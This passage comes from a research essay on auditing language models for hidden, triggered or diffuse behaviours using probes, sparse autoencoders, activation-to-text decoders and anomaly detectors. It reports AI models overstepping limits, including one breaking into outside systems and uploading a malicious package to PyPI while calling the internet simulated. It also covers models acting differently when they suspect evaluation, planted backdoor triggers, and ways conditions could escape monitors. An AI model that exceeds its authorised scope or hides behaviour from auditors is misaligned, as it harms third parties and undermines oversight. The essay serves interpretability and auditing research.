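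SAEs did better on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. They revealed latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which the investigator followed up with questions. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With prompting tools, it succeeded in 15, so activations were still not the best source of evidence.

These audits are a weak test of the structural priors. Most of the trigger conditions are a single recognisable circumstance, and some behaviours hardly appear at all. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models using preregistered criteria. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, and the paper's auditing method worked on all of them. A failed audit of one of the other six could mean that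 there was little to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Conditions that no efficient test can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can in theory plant a behaviour that no efficient test can detect. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a behaviour by accident because, as with large parities, gradient descent gets almost no signal from a partly correct solution. The risk therefore comes mainly from people who can alter a model or its training data. Restricting and recording access to the model and its data is a more promising defence than a better search for interactions.

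### Dispositions spread over many weak contributions

A model's tendency to flatter users, or to favour one country, may come from thousands of small contributions. That would break the assumption that only a few components matter. But if the contributions add together, a linear method can find the tendency where a sparse method fails.

Suppose a disposition shifts each of 4,000 numbers in an activation by 0.05 standard deviations, and the noise in each number is independent. Ranking examples by any single number places a random affected example above a random unaffected one only 51% of the time. Ranking them by the best weighted sum of all 4,000 does so 99% of the time. If a researcher estimates the weights from 1,000 examples of each kind, the ranking is still correct about 95% of the time, but with only 100 of each this falls to 77%.

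A probe learns from the contrast between two sets of activations, so training examples are hard to get for a disposition that affects every answer. Because there is no contrast within the same model, researchers would need another model without the disposition, or a prompt that suppresses it.

Auditors may not need to examine a model's internals to detect some behaviours. In AuditBench, flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appeared in ordinary responses, and the investigator reliably identified them by chatting with the model. A weak bias that is not obvious in any single answer is harder to detect, because auditors could find it only by comparing many answers.

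The planted models are weak evidence of how diffuse a natural disposition would be after months of training on many tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour with a rank-64 adapter, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to 64 directions. They warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, so behaviours that emerge more diffusely may be harder to audit.

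### Judging whether a situation is real

A model that behaves well only in tests has to detect when it is being tested. This is usually called evaluation awareness, and a model can have it even if its output never mentions a test. The evidence may be spread across the wording, the tools and the plausibility of the people involved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), their tool for turning activations into written descriptions. They read the descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned a test. They also flagged 4% of internal coding sessions. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false-alarm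 rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts, so small differences in this measure mean little.

They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. One rewrite turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within the noise. Each rewrite changed many cues at once, so the results do not show which cues matter or whether they interact.

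A model can also make the opposite error and treat a real system as a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

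Anthropic later showed each tool output from that run, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning treated them as real about 1% of the time, described them as simulated 72% of the time and otherwise didn't address the question. Context clearly changed how the model described the evidence, but this doesn't establish an interaction. If the percentages were probabilities, subtracting a constant 5.9 from the log-odds would produce the same drop from 79% to 1%, so the effects of individual cues could still be additive. The comparison is also between answers to a direct question and unprompted remarks.

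Further experiments edited the transcript and let the model continue. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload raised the share of continuations that acknowledged it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions outside the exercise stayed near 45%. Explicitly stating that the host was on the live public internet stopped the planned upload completely, although 22% of continuations then looked for a simulated place to upload the package. The jump resembles a threshold, and a threshold on a sum of cues makes the cues interact. But the experiment did not vary the cues separately, so it cannot show how many must combine.

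When Anthropic inserted a reminder about which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. Masking messages in one fixed transcript would not reveal this effect of timing, because a mask records only whether each message is present. A search over pairs of actions would also be very large, since 1,900 actions form about 1.8 million pairs.

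Another incident is better suited to sparse methods, because one kind of cue, authorisation, accounted for most of the difference in the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays of the transcript, a record showing that the company was long established reduced the rate of action against it only from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

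Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. The company searched its training data and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning may therefore be a diffuse disposition, but a tendency with several causes in training could still have a compact representation inside the model.

### Reading the result of a combination

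The success of probes and steering vectors suggests a strong reply to concern about high-order interactions: a model can write the result of a complicated combination along one direction. Suppose the combination has twelve cues, and let $u$ be 1 when all of them are present and 0 otherwise. The activation then has the form

$$x=u\,d+\text{everything else},$$

where $d$ is a fixed direction. As a function of the prompt, $u$ is an interaction of order twelve. As a function of the activation, it is a single linear term. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters however many cues went into $u$.

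According to the reply, models might work this way because computing a result once takes less computation than recomputing it in each of the many later components that need it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that Gaperon recognises its triggers before most of its layers have run, using some of the same attention heads that it uses to process ordinary French or German text.

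Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tested the idea by training SAEs on Gaperon. They looked for latents that responded to triggered prompts but not to translation requests or ordinary text, then tried to use them to control the language switch. In the best French run at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, one latent separated triggered text from the controls with an F1 score of 0.999. Adding a selected latent's direction on prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time, and ablating the selected latents reduced French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Although the trigger was a condition on three words, its effect was, to a good approximation, first-order in the SAE latents.

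Other results from 2025 and 2026 point the same way:

- **Evaluation awareness.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 with the same kind of vector that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding it increased the awareness that NLAs measured on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced the measured awareness.
- **Rewards.** In a toy test, the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA description to turn "reward" into "penalty" and converted the edit into a change at one prompt token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.
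- **Personas and emergent misalignment.** Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow task. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) that uses SAEs to trace it to latents for personas. They also cite probes that detect when a sleeper agent, a model with a planted trigger, is misbehaving.
- **Refusal.** In a small open model, Erramilli's additive map predicted nearly all the variation in refusal scores.

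The evidence on deception is less encouraging. The honesty tool in AuditBench steered models by adding a direction computed from pairs of honest and dishonest answers. This changed the models' answers without making them more accurate. The steered outputs often included false confessions of misalignment, and the investigator wasted effort following them up. A probe that only reads such a direction might do better, since this test covered steering.

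Detecting a condition is also easier than controlling the behaviour. At the same layer of Gaperon, Antoun and colleagues found latents in the attention and MLP outputs that detected the French trigger with a perfect F1 score, but steering with latents from those sites almost never produced French. For German, ablating latents in the main vector reduced the rate of switching from 92% to zero, while adding them had almost no effect. This gap is a problem for someone trying to remove the behaviour, but not for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm.

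### Where the reply fails

Training a probe requires examples of the condition it should detect. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, and these classified ordinary French correctly at every layer. But the same probes classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, missing the signal that was about to make the model write French. The researchers infer that this signal follows a direction perpendicular to the one for ordinary French, but this is uncertain because their estimate of the French direction was unstable in many of those layers.

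*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for carefully chosen data among the main limits of probes. It also notes that probes detect correlations, so a successful probe may have learned something that merely accompanies the condition it is meant to detect.

SAEs reduce the need for labelled examples but do not remove it. Antoun and colleagues trained some SAEs on data without the trigger text, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. At layer 15, the best latents still reached F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but at layer 26 the best French score was 0.17. They chose the best latents using triggered prompts, which a real auditor would not have when searching through tens of thousands of latents.

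Another failure occurs when the condition is not yet active. Suppose a neuron computes

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_{12}-11),$$

where each $x_i$ is 1 if cue $i$ is present. With eleven cues the output is zero, exactly as it is with none. Nothing appears along $d$ until the last cue arrives, so a probe on activations gives no early warning. A less exact mechanism might leak a partial signal, and the weights contain the mechanism throughout, but reading it from the weights is the problem that circuit research has not solved. During deployment, a probe that already knows the direction can still raise an alarm when the condition is finally met. An audit beforehand gets no such chance.

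A behaviour may also depend on a combination of information that no single activation represents. A long task can spread a decision over many small steps, each with an ordinary justification, and several agents can each hold part of the relevant information. There is little direct evidence for this. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected an evaluation, yet the suspicion did not appear in NLA descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The information may have been confined to a few tokens, or the tool may have missed it.

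The bottleneck in Gaperon follows partly from the transformer architecture, so it is weaker evidence against this possibility than it looks. Corrupting the last trigger position at any layer removed about 95% or more of the French signal, but the researchers measured the next token, which a transformer computes from the vector at the last position. A behaviour that unfolds over thousands of tokens has no comparable point through which everything must pass.

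Even a gathered result may be readable only at certain layers. In Gaperon's final layer, the best French latent activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on such prompts. By that layer, the trigger signal had largely become an ordinary preference for French words.

### Methods that assume less structure

Some methods avoid both the search over combinations and the need to name a concept in advance. They make other assumptions instead.

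| Method | What it avoids | What it assumes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Searching combinations of cues | Labelled examples, and a result along one direction |
| Activation-to-text decoder | Choosing a concept or a fixed dictionary | The information is active at the chosen token and layer, and the decoder describes it accurately |
| Anomaly detector | Knowing the behaviour | Trusted normal data, and bad behaviour that looks unusual |
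| Comparison with an earlier model | Knowing the trigger | The earlier model lacks the behaviour |

NLAs are the most developed of the activation-to-text decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models. An auditing agent that used NLAs and ordinary chat could identify the hidden goal without searching the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help. The NLA was not trained on the documents that taught the model about these biases, but it began as a copy of the model, so its weights already contained that knowledge.

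The choice of layer greatly affected what the NLAs described. An NLA just before the middle of the model described the general goal of pleasing reward models. Another NLA two thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the goal behind them. An auditor who had read only the later layer's output would have missed that goal, although both NLAs worked as intended.

NLA descriptions also contain invented details. Their descriptions of the input were more accurate about general themes than about names or quotations, and true claims recurred across neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. Researchers therefore look for repeated themes. This rule is sensible for claims about the text, which they can check, but untested for claims about what a model believes. The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations, so the descriptions also omit some information.

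In the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found 234 actions in which Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated a real environment. Anthropic considers this result inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

An NLA reads one activation at a time, so it has little opportunity to combine evidence that the model has not combined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as an advantage over asking the model a follow-up question, which may prompt it to draw a new conclusion. But it also means an NLA can miss a result that the model never gathers in one place. Activation oracles answer a researcher's questions about an activation, so the question can also suggest an answer. Rewording a question shifted their scores by up to ten percentage points.

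An anomaly detector needs no description of the behaviour. In one simple version, researchers collect activations on trusted inputs, compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and score each new activation $x$ by

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The score rises quickly along directions that rarely vary in normal use. A trigger that activates one of these directions would therefore stand out even if it combined fifty cues. Older backdoor defences use related ideas. Antoun and colleagues mention methods that cluster activations or look for statistical traces of poisoned training examples.

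Harmless inputs are often unusual too. The five-cue trigger occurs 100 times in ten million conversations. A detector that catches every case but also flags 0.1% of normal conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Long autonomous tasks make this worse, since few of them resemble earlier ones. The detector would also miss a disposition present in every answer, because that disposition would be part of the normal behaviour it is trained on.

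Comparing a model with an earlier version can expose a disposition of that kind. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than prompting did. This works best when the change is narrow and an earlier version without it is available. If a disposition developed gradually during the main training run, every earlier version also differs from the final model in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the disposition.
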